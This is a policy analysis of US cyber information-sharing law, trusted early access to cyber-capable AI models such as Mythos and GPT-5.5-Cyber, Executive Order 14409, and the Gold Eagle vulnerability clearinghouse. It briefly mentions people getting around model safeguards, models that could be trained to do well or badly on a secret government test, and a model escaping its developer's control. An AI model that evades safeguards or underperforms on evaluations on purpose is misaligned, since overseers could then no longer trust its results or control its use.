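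Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that Congress should update them, for instance to include distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. This seems right, because uncertainty about whether a definition applies can slow down a firm that has to decide now whether to share information, even if a judge would eventually rule that it does.

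Experts consulted by GAO had similar concerns. They said uncertainty about liability was a major reason firms were reluctant to share information about AI tools voluntarily, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). GAO includes better sharing of threat information among its 16 policy options but doesn't say which should come first.

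The House of Representatives has already passed a possible fix. Section 1706 of its annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. It would also require the government to remain able to share indicators in real time and to keep offering voluntary technical help to organisations that use them. That help could matter most to small utilities, which may not know what to do with a warning.

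### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress originally set the act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, just as the federal government shut down for lack of funding, and has since depended on short extensions in spending laws.

| Dates | Status of the act |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the law that ended the shutdown |
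| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third |

Wiley Rein reports that the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date. A firm that shared indicators in October 2025 therefore seems to have regained its protection four months later. That helps if somebody sues, but the firm couldn't have counted on it when deciding whether to share the indicators.

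The House first approved a version of the third extension lasting until 4 December, but the Senate voted 90–6 on 8 August for one lasting until 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*. The House accepted the later date on 1 September by 370–48, and President Trump signed the bill the next day, according to News' *Trump signs spending bill to prevent US government shutdown* (2026). These wide margins reflect support for keeping the government open more than any view about cybersecurity.

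Members of both parties support a longer renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. He wants to add an amendment that would stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict what people say. He told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal to send the FBI to threaten Twitter or Facebook. Paul is angry partly because CISA tried to influence how posts were moderated during the Biden administration.

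The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, says Paul is confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials. Peters is partly right, because a bank's report of a malicious address has very little to do with posts about an election. Paul could pursue his amendment in a separate bill. But a senator gets more attention for a proposal by attaching it to a law that other people badly want, so Paul may understand the difference better than Peters suggests.

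Two other routes remained open at the start of December. The first was the defence bill. In a letter of 1 November, 35 business associations asked negotiators to use it. The House passed its version in July, but a vote to begin debating the Senate's version failed by 50 to 46. Democrats voted against starting the debate, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited the war with Iran and the size of the budget.

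The second was another temporary spending law. The White House sent Congress a list of funding requests for a measure it said could last until 31 March, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A senior House Democrat preferred one lasting until February. Lawmakers had still not agreed around 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The last three spending laws extended the act, so a fourth might too, if its drafters include an extension.

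Paul's position will weaken in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers and he loses the committee chair. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored his plain ten-year extension. Paul could still slow a bill from the minority, but he could no longer keep it off the committee's agenda.

Daniel has suggested renewing the current act for a medium term and using that time to update it for AI. This looks like the most practical option. A ten-year renewal without changes would prolong the doubts about AI unnecessarily, while another three-month extension would leave lawmakers little time to do anything but prepare for the next deadline.

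### What the lapses did to sharing

Sharing doesn't seem to have collapsed in October 2025, though one might have expected it to if the act were as important as its supporters claim. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* concluded that the real effect had been limited, but gave no figures. A year after the original expiry, Daniel said he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing.

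Daniel sees a lot of sharing, and he had no obvious reason to play down the problem, since he wants Congress to renew the act. But his members had joined his organisation to share information. They already had contracts, habits and staff assigned to send reports, so they were the firms least likely to stop. The first lapse also lasted only six weeks, and many firms probably expected Congress to end it.

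He was more worried about firms that hadn't started, and said the act's uncertain status had possibly discouraged new organisations from setting up or expanding sharing programmes. This is plausible because most of the work comes at the beginning. A hospital that wants to join the automated programme has to negotiate an agreement, install a server and persuade its lawyers. If the legal protection might lapse in ten weeks, the hospital has a good reason to wait. Participation statistics won't fall as a result, because they never included the hospital.

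Some predictions about a longer lapse look exaggerated. The Congressional Research Service warns that the market for cybersecurity services between companies "may collapse" without the act's explicit authorisations, but companies sold such services before 2015 and kept selling them in October 2025. A longer lapse seems more likely to lead to higher prices, longer contracts and slower reports. The business associations' November letter makes a more modest and more convincing claim that speed depends on legal certainty.

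A lapse would also affect Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws. Industry groups told Congress in July that the administration had made clear Gold Eagle depended on the act.

### Does sharing stop attacks?

Supporters' best-known example is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group that broke into US telecoms networks. Wiley Rein says the act made a stronger response possible. Companies worked with the FBI and other agencies to contain the intruders in the United States, and passed information to 80 other countries where the group had targeted networks.

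That is a considerable achievement, and a warning to 80 countries could have protected many companies. But it is hard to know how much the act contributed. The FBI praised the cooperation, not the act, and telecoms companies facing foreign spies might have cooperated anyway. The attackers were also already inside the first networks when the response began, and sharing information about an attack can limit its spread but not protect its first victims.

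The evidence from the automated programme is less encouraging. The Homeland Security inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators it shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. The act was in force throughout, so legal protection isn't enough to keep up the volume of sharing. But volume is an imperfect measure. One new address that arrives in time is more useful than a thousand stale ones, and a programme that removed duplicates would appear to shrink.

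The act has a better record on privacy. When Congress debated it, critics feared that companies would share customers' personal information along with technical information about threats. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews have not found any personal information shared in breach of the act.

A better test of usefulness would be how often recipients blocked an attack because of someone else's report, and how long the report took to arrive. ISACs could collect both figures from their members without naming anyone. Measuring the delay would be especially helpful now, because a delay that was tolerable when attackers changed their tools every few months may be too long if they change them every few days.

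### Who receives the report

Even when the law protects companies that share threat reports, the government needs skilled staff to use them. Daniel said that CISA had issued fewer alerts in the year after the act first expired. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had also begun adding details to only some of the public records of software flaws. He blamed both changes on a lack of federal staff and money.

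The second change makes patching harder. A hospital with two security staff may depend on those details to decide which of the week's flaws to fix first. Without them, it has to research the flaws itself or guess. Large banks can buy the same information from a private company, so the cuts hurt them less.

CISA has become stricter with federal agencies over the same period. In June 2026, it ordered them to fix the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, Bureaucracy Times reports. The order doesn't bind private companies, but they can adopt the same deadlines.

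The government also had no advisory council for talking to industry for 16 months, between abolishing CIPAC in March 2025 and setting up ANCHOR-CI in July 2026. That gap included the three months after the Mythos announcement. Companies and officials could still contact each other directly, but a council helps those who don't know whom to contact.

A new council can't replace the 2015 sharing act, but it can offer protections that the act doesn't. Suppose an electricity company and a telecoms company meet officials to plan for a failure of both their networks. They would have to discuss weak points, suppliers and which customers to reconnect first. Much of this is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure, so the act's protection from liability might not cover it. The companies' lawyers may tell them to say less, even though this discussion would help most in an emergency.

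In November, House Republicans introduced four bills on AI and cybersecurity, two of which would add to CISA's abilities. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes one that would set up a pilot scheme to bring in AI specialists from universities, national laboratories and companies. The other would create a board at CISA to investigate major incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend how to prevent a repeat. Nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of the board's findings, which should make victims more willing to talk. Neither bill would do much to help a hospital that needs an urgent warning.

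### How Britain handles the same problem

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) relies less on firms to start the process. An organisation registers its internet addresses and website names with the centre's free Early Warning service, and the centre alerts it when information suggests that one of them is compromised or exposed. A small firm can use the service even if it has nothing to offer in return. This lets firms free-ride, but that is worth accepting if they would otherwise get no warnings.

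To reassure firms that fear their regulators, the centre has also agreed with the Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law, not to pass on what a victim tells it in confidence unless the victim consents. The bank in the earlier example could therefore ask the centre for help without automatically opening a case against itself, though it might still have to report the breach to the commissioner separately.

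The American act is broader, because an agreement between two British public bodies can't protect a company from a customer's lawsuit or an antitrust claim. But the British promise doesn't expire if Parliament fails to agree on a budget. Even while the American act has lapsed, CISA and the banking supervisors could make a similar promise by publicly agreeing on what they would do with a victim's report. A bank's lawyers would still worry about private lawsuits, but they would have one less reason to hold the report back.

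## Early access to powerful models for defenders

Trusted access lets a bank look for its own weaknesses before an attack, whereas a shared warning helps only after someone else has been attacked. An AI developer gives vetted defenders a model, or a less restricted version of it, that the public can't use. The defenders use it to search their software for weaknesses and repair what they find, ideally before attackers get anything as good.

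Defenders don't have long to use early access, because open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber skill. When a severe flaw is found, the program's maker commonly gets up to 90 days to write a patch before anyone publishes the flaw, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). If a defender takes a month to find and confirm a flaw in a widely used program, the maker uses all 90 days, and customers need two more months to install the patch, the whole repair takes about six months. That is fast enough for a seven-month lag but not for a four-month one.

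### Project Glasswing

Anthropic controls access to Mythos Preview mainly by choosing which organisations may use it. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it also launched Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations could use the model for defence only. Crisanto and colleagues list Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase among the launch partners. Other participants built or maintained important software and could use the model to scan open-source code as well as their own.

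Anthropic counted about 50 partners at first, few of them from power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries on 2 June, including organisations from all four industries. The company declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), but the Financial Times identified several, including Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions.

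Anthropic chose Glasswing partners whose failure would hurt many others. It estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners are vendors, so when they fix a flaw in their own product, every customer that installs the update gets the fix. This is a sensible way to allocate limited access. But Anthropic also thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand.

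On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against cyber misuse. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. This brought Anthropic closer to OpenAI's approach, because it now restricted what the public could do with its best model instead of withholding the model entirely.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, two months before Mythos Preview. It made GPT-5.5 generally available in April, and in May it set out three levels of access in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

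| Version | Who can use it | Typical security work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Reviewing and repairing code |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Approved people and organisations | Confirming flaws, analysing malicious programs, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller approved group, with stronger checks | Authorised attacks, such as penetration tests |

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React, software that many websites use. A user asks for a working exploit to check a repair. The ordinary version refuses or offers a harmless scanner instead. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. It still declines to run the exploit against a live website, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for doing that.

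GPT-5.5-Cyber is mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. The advantage for defenders therefore depends on how well GPT-5.5's safeguards work. A criminal who gets around them has a model about as good as the defenders' own. Under the original Glasswing, the criminal would have had to break into a partner or Anthropic to get the model. However, OpenAI can offer access to far more people, including individual researchers.

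Applicants describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI reviews each request, and signing a contract does not guarantee approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Since 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models have needed a phishing-resistant login. Organisations can instead confirm that their own login system is phishing-resistant. Approved users must test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and safeguards still block activities such as stealing passwords.

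Approval does not automatically include "zero data retention", under which OpenAI would keep no copy of what a customer sends. This should matter to banks in particular, because some of what they send may describe flaws they haven't repaired, the same information that AFME didn't want the ECB to collect.

### What the partners found

Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 2 June, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found about 2,000 bugs, including about 400 of high or critical severity. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls.

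Crisanto and colleagues add that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic reported on them. That figure and the 10,000 come from different Anthropic reports, so together they don't show that about 9,900 serious flaws remained open in June. A low repair rate is also normal soon after discovery, when makers are still writing patches.

Anthropic published all these figures, so its commercial motive matters here too. The ESRB says that data on real-world use is scarce but that the available evidence is broadly consistent. It seems safe to conclude that the partners found a great many real flaws, though the count of 10,000 serious ones may not be exact. OpenAI gave no comparable count in May, saying only that early users of GPT-5.5-Cyber had confirmed some severe flaws and that it would publish details later.

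A count of flaws doesn't show how many attacks the programme prevented, because attackers might never have found most of those flaws. It would be more useful to know how many serious flaws the partners fixed before a similar model became widely available. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. Many partners have also started using Mythos Preview to write patches, and Anthropic plans to give more of its support to repairs.

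### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Anthropic and OpenAI designed these programmes themselves. On 2 June, the day Glasswing expanded, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gives the government a say in who gets early access. The White House published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

The order tells agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify.

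If a model qualifies, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes this as 30 days before release, but the order's wording also puts the government ahead of the banks and power companies that might get early access. Officials could use the time to protect federal systems and judge how urgently others need the model. But if open-weight models keep improving during that time, a 30-day wait could use up as much as a quarter of a four-month head start over them.

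The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. Officials may know about threats to a small electricity company that Anthropic has never heard of, and a bank regulator knows which payment firms the others depend on. But the order sets no selection criteria, so officials could favour politically connected companies. A firm they left out would have no right of appeal, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

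All of this is voluntary for developers. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or any requirement to get permission before release. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". In his view, existing national security laws give the government no obvious power to make a company hand over a model.

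The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses how much the order sets up even though it is voluntary, including the NSA's test and the government's period of early access. Developers also have reasons to cooperate that the order doesn't mention. They may want government contracts, and they know that the government can cause them problems in other ways, as it did for Anthropic ten days later.

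The order also deals with firms that would struggle to get early access on their own. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help critical infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. These tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order sets no target for how many hospitals to reach, and it provides no new money, since everything in it depends on funds that Congress makes available.

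### A finished framework that the public can't read

The agencies had 60 days to create the test and the voluntary framework, and they met the deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and officials arranged to discuss the final version with industry on 4 August.

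The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies that month. It mostly left out smaller developers and those that release open-source models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the political left and right then asked President Trump to publish the framework. In their letter of 9 September, they praised the administration's aims but argued that the rules for reviewing models must be public (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). They wrote that the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of the review (quoted in Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The next day, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the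 framework was still unpublished, and the White House doesn't appear to have released it since.

There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. Developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify, because publishing it would help an attacker very little. A small developer needs to know whom to contact, how long a review takes and who will see its model, and a hospital that hopes to become a trusted partner needs to know how to apply.

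The secrecy also makes the framework hard to judge, because outsiders can't check whether the government is using its 30 days well or whether any community bank has gained access through joint selection. OpenAI did something similar to joint selection before the framework existed, when it gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June and told the US government who they were. This suggests that the largest developers might have cooperated without a framework, although the order may have encouraged OpenAI to cooperate.

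Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a later White House measure, a one-page agreement of 29 September in which six AI developers promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The accord may make it less likely that a powerful model escapes its developer's control, but it doesn't give a water company access to one. A new task force, announced on 4 October, is due to consult infrastructure providers and report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its report would be a good place to state how many small operators the June order has helped.

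### Nineteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government issued an export control directive covering both models. It feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Crisanto and colleagues report that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone who wasn't a US citizen.

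The ESRB gives a different account, saying that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to comply and that Glasswing had "effectively halted". The US Commerce Secretary later allowed about 100 vetted US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, so some American users had probably lost access too. Cutting everyone off may have been the easiest way to obey a rule based on citizenship, because a bank in New York employs engineers from many countries and Anthropic couldn't easily tell which of them was using the model.

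The 100 organisations, which included government agencies, banks and infrastructure providers, regained access to the version with fewer safeguards while Fable 5, the more heavily protected version, remained restricted. This would make sense if officials were mainly worried about who was using the models, since they could vet 100 organisations but not the general public. The government lifted the directive on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard against the method that worried officials.

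The directive also shows that the government could restrict foreign use of a model already on sale. That gives any developer with foreign customers a strong reason to volunteer for testing first, even though Hogue-Spears may be right that the government can't force it to submit a model.

### Dependence on American models

European banks had already faced months of uncertain access before the directive. At first, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave EU institutions access to its restricted cyber models. Both later extended access to some EU institutions, though not in every member state, and then Anthropic withdrew its newest models. The ESRB concludes that early access to future models "cannot be assumed". Its July note still describes access to Anthropic's newest models as revoked, although the US government had lifted the directive on 1 July. The conclusion still holds, because access could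 be withdrawn again.

How much a bank lost during those 19 days depended on what it used the models for. The bank described earlier, which finds 120 flaws a week, fixes 60 and has a backlog of 600, could stop scanning for three weeks and its engineers would still have plenty to repair. It would miss some new and serious flaws, but the interruption would be tolerable overall.

A bank that relied on Fable 5 to sort security alerts or answer customers would have been in more trouble, because that work can't wait three weeks. Such a disruption is closer to what APRA warned about in late June. The directive supports that warning, and a bank can't negotiate with a foreign commerce department as it would with a supplier.

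The ESRB goes further and warns that a foreign government could use access to put pressure on the EU. The June directive is weaker evidence for that, because officials had a specific technical concern and lifted the restriction once Anthropic had dealt with it. But vetted American organisations still regained access to Mythos 5 before any European bank did, so a government can leave foreign firms exposed for longer than its own without intending to harm them. The ESRB thinks restrictions could become permanent and reach even academic research if the US came to treat such models as it treats other technology with military uses.

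The usual advice to keep a second supplier helps only partly. A bank in Frankfurt could apparently have switched from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 in June, but both suppliers are under the same government. The ESRB names Mistral, a French company, as the only prominent AI provider based in the EU. A bank could also keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own machines. The model would be months behind the best closed models, but it would be a dependable backup because nobody could switch it off. That same feature makes open-weight models dangerous in an attacker's hands.

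European authorities are trying to build their own capacity. The European Commission plans to be able to evaluate models' cyber capabilities from 2027, and to work with the EU's cybersecurity agency on a secure platform for testing AI. These projects could help the authorities understand a danger sooner, but they wouldn't give European banks a right to use American models.

### Large firms and the risk of leaks

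Early access helps large firms in two ways. JPMorgan Chase could search its own systems for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview while most of its competitors could not. A security company with early access can build better products than a rival without it. The ESRB worries that early access could give banks outside the EU a competitive advantage over those inside it.

However, part of the benefit reaches everyone. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a community bank that competes with JPMorgan gets the same patch as JPMorgan, but it gains only a safer partner when JPMorgan repairs an app used solely by its own customers. The case for giving large firms priority is therefore strongest for makers of shared software and companies that run payment systems, and weaker for a large bank scanning its own apps. An AI developer could reasonably ask such a bank to report any flaws it finds in shared code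 in return for access.

Admitting more firms reduces this unfairness but makes leaks more likely, even if every partner is fairly careful. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each partner has a 0.1% chance per month of letting its access fall into the wrong hands. The chance of at least one leak in six months is then about 26% with 50 partners and about 70% with 200.

The damage from a breach depends on what is stolen. Anthropic and OpenAI run the models on computers they control, so they can close a stolen account. A stolen copy of the model would be far worse because nobody could recall it. A stolen list of unpatched flaws might be just as harmful until the patches were ready. Strict login rules help protect accounts, but partners also have to protect what the model finds. The executive order asks for safeguards against leaks and dishonest insiders when the government uses a covered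 model, and private partners need the same safeguards.

### Access without the staff to use it

Small firms have the most trouble using early access to fix security flaws. The ESRB says that some security costs are fixed, such as licences, staff and dealing with regulators, and that smaller institutions struggle to find specialists. If a security engineer and the necessary tools cost $200,000 a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a bank with revenue of $1 billion and 2% for one with $10 million.

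Suppose a rural hospital with two IT staff gets a covered frontier model under the executive order. The staff use it to find 40 possible flaws in the system that stores patient records. They have to work out which are real, then report those to the company that wrote the software and wait for a fix, because they can't repair it themselves. That company could have found the same flaws and repaired them for all its customers at once.

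The hospital could still use a model to check its own passwords, settings and old equipment, and it may not need a restricted one. Anthropic already sells Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan code and suggest patches. Many small operators would benefit more from another person to install updates than from a place in Glasswing.

Small firms could also share specialists. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry schemes so that financial institutions can respond to frontier models together. A hundred community banks might jointly employ five engineers, who would scan each bank's systems in turn and help with repairs.

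OpenAI's rules could make it harder for shared security teams to test banks' systems. OpenAI reserves Trusted Access for an organisation's own staff and bans resale or use by outside customers, though it allows testing on someone else's system with explicit permission. The ban is a reasonable defence against leaks, since OpenAI can't vet people it doesn't know about. But small banks and hospitals usually buy their security from another company. OpenAI is working with security vendors such as Cisco and SentinelOne on products that would give their customers some of the benefit. It could also approve shared teams as a separate category, making the team responsible for the model and requiring each bank's written permission for the tests.

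## A clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

Security teams with early access to a powerful model often scan the same popular programs, so several teams may find the same flaw and report it separately. The program's maintainers have to read every report, work out which flaws are real and write the patches. On 14 July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a central clearinghouse, to take on part of this work. It collects vulnerability reports, removes duplicates, checks the reports and sends them to whoever can fix the flaws.

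Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the June order that also covers early access to models, directed the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make one, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

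### From a report to a patch

A bank that scans the open-source programs it uses and finds 300 possible flaws can send them to Gold Eagle, which takes AI-generated reports in bulk. CISA wants people with ordinary reports to keep using an older website, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), according to Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The CERT Coordination Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has run VINCE since 2020.

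The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* shows that a useful report includes the product and version, a description of the flaw, the access an attacker would need and, if possible, a working demonstration. Each submission can include only one file and should cover only one product, so the form suits a researcher with one flaw to report much better than a bank with 300.

The next step is to remove duplicates. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) explains that Idaho National Laboratory, which supports CISA's disclosure work, compares new reports with the public catalogue of known flaws and with its own old cases. AI reports probably make this harder, because two models can describe the same flaw quite differently.

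Somebody then has to confirm that each flaw is real, usually by reproducing it. OpenAI did this in October, when it searched the Linux kernel with an unreleased model. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the search produced 2,300 candidate flaws, of which OpenAI reproduced 1,700. The search also produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

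According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle ranks the confirmed flaws and passes on those that meet the requirements of CISA's disclosure programme. Each of these becomes a case in VINCE, and an analyst puts the finder in touch with the software's maker, who writes the patch. CISA, the maker and the finder then try to publish at the same time, so that users hear about the flaw and the patch together.

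After developers fix a flaw, the patch may take time to reach the organisations that use the software. The Linux kernel's developers fixed a serious networking flaw in mid-October, but on 31 October Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many companies, still listed their versions as vulnerable. Somebody was already scanning the internet for affected servers. When Gold Eagle launched, its administrators were still building a system to tell affected organisations about flaws without leaking them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

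The executive order also calls for participants to coordinate their scanning, so that they don't all pay to search the same code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing flaws, told reporters that this works only for "people inside the tent". She expects most of the saving to come from stopping government agencies from duplicating one another's scans (Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026)). The kernel search supports her view, because during the ten days it ran, other contributors patched more than 100 other flaws of the same type and publicly discussed about 300 more.

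### Ranking a flaw

At launch the White House didn't say how Gold Eagle ranks flaws, as SecurityWeek noted. It may use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, a method that CISA and the CERT Coordination Center already share, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The method doesn't give a flaw a score. In CISA's version, an analyst answers four questions:

- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a working exploit?
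- Could an attacker automate the attack and repeat it against many targets?
- Would success give the attacker total or only partial control of the software?
- Would the harm to the organisation's essential work and to the public be low, medium or high?

The answers lead through a decision tree to one of four results. "Track" means patching on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means patching sooner than normal. "Act" means patching as soon as possible, with senior managers involved.

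One example is php2shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind up to 70% of websites. CISA reported in October that attackers were exploiting them. An attacker needed no login and could run code on the server, so the attack was easy to automate and gave total control. A hospital might use PHP for both its appointment site, where the harm would be medium, and its canteen menu, where it would be low.

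| What is known about the flaw | Appointment site | Canteen menu |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks and no published exploit | Track | Track |
| Attacks under way, total control | Act | Attend |
| Attacks under way, partial control | Attend | Attend |

The last row matters because Hackaday reported on 30 October that researchers were still struggling to demonstrate a complete attack. CISA had already added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and given federal agencies until 29 October to patch them, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. That was sensible, since an unnecessary emergency patch usually does less harm than a break-in.

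The first row is a problem for a clearinghouse because most flaws that reach Gold Eagle should be ones nobody has attacked yet, so the tree would send many of them to "Track". But attackers can now use AI to write an exploit soon after they learn of a flaw, so an organisation that waits for the answer to change may have only hours to respond. The CERT Coordination Center has a separate tree for deciding which new reports to coordinate. It takes account of how many makers a flaw affects and whether public safety is at risk, so it suits this stage better.

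Moussouris also objects that one body can't set the right order of repairs for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She is right about the fourth question, as the canteen menu shows, but Gold Eagle could answer the first three once for everyone and leave only the fourth to the hospital.

### Who runs it, and why a university holds the reports

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon). One advantage of the Treasury's role is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos Preview. Moussouris argues that the Treasury has neither experience coordinating work on flaws nor relationships with the people who fix them, whereas CISA and the CERT Coordination Center have both. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather restaff CISA and sees no reason for a new body.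 In August, CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. This partly addresses both objections, if CISA has enough staff left to do the work.

SEI is a federally funded research and development centre, an independent organisation that does long-term work for the government. K&L Gates explains that such a centre has to avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. A database maker can therefore show SEI an unpatched flaw without worrying that SEI will use it to sell a rival product. A bank may also be more willing to confide in a university centre than in its regulator.

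SEI's status doesn't guarantee trust. In 2003, a security company accused the same centre, CERT, of passing the company's findings to potential competitors. Moussouris also says the centre doesn't have enough funding for the analysts that a programme of this size needs, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

SEI's role may also be shrinking. CISA announced that a new platform, VINCE-NT, would launch on 17 September and that the agency would accept reports only through it after 17 November. CISA didn't say in the announcement who would host the platform. At the end of November, the CERT Coordination Center still described VINCE-NT on its website as "launching soon". If CISA hosts the platform itself, companies will lose some of the separation from government that made SEI attractive.

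### When patching is the slow step

An example with invented numbers shows how much time a clearinghouse can save. Suppose Gold Eagle receives 10,000 reports, of which 30% are duplicates and the other 7,000 all describe real flaws. Its staff validate 500 flaws a week, which takes 14 weeks. The software makers patch 200 a week, which takes 35 weeks. Because the makers can start as soon as the first flaws arrive, the whole job takes about 35 weeks rather than 49.

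If a better model let the staff validate 1,000 flaws a week, they would finish in 7 weeks, but the end date would not change because the makers would still need 35 weeks.

Defenders have recently had a lead of four to seven months, or about 17 to 30 weeks, over attackers who use open-weight models. At 200 patches a week, the software makers would fix 3,400 flaws in 17 weeks and leave 3,600 open. After 30 weeks, 1,000 would still be open. To finish within 17 weeks, they would have to patch about 410 a week, roughly double that rate. They would have even less time than this, because finding the flaws and installing the patches also take up part of the lead.

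In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck" because coordination doesn't create the engineers or the maintenance time needed to install fixes. Federal agencies were already missing deadlines to fix flaws on CISA's list of more than 1,600 that attackers have exploited.

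But the order of repairs matters too. Suppose 10% of the 7,000 flaws are dangerous. If the makers patch flaws in the order they arrive, they may not reach the last dangerous one until week 35. If Gold Eagle marks the dangerous flaws and the makers patch those first, they finish them in about week 14, soon after validation ends. Doubling the speed of validation brings this forward to about week 7. Faster triage can therefore prevent a lot of harm if the ranking is good and the makers follow it.

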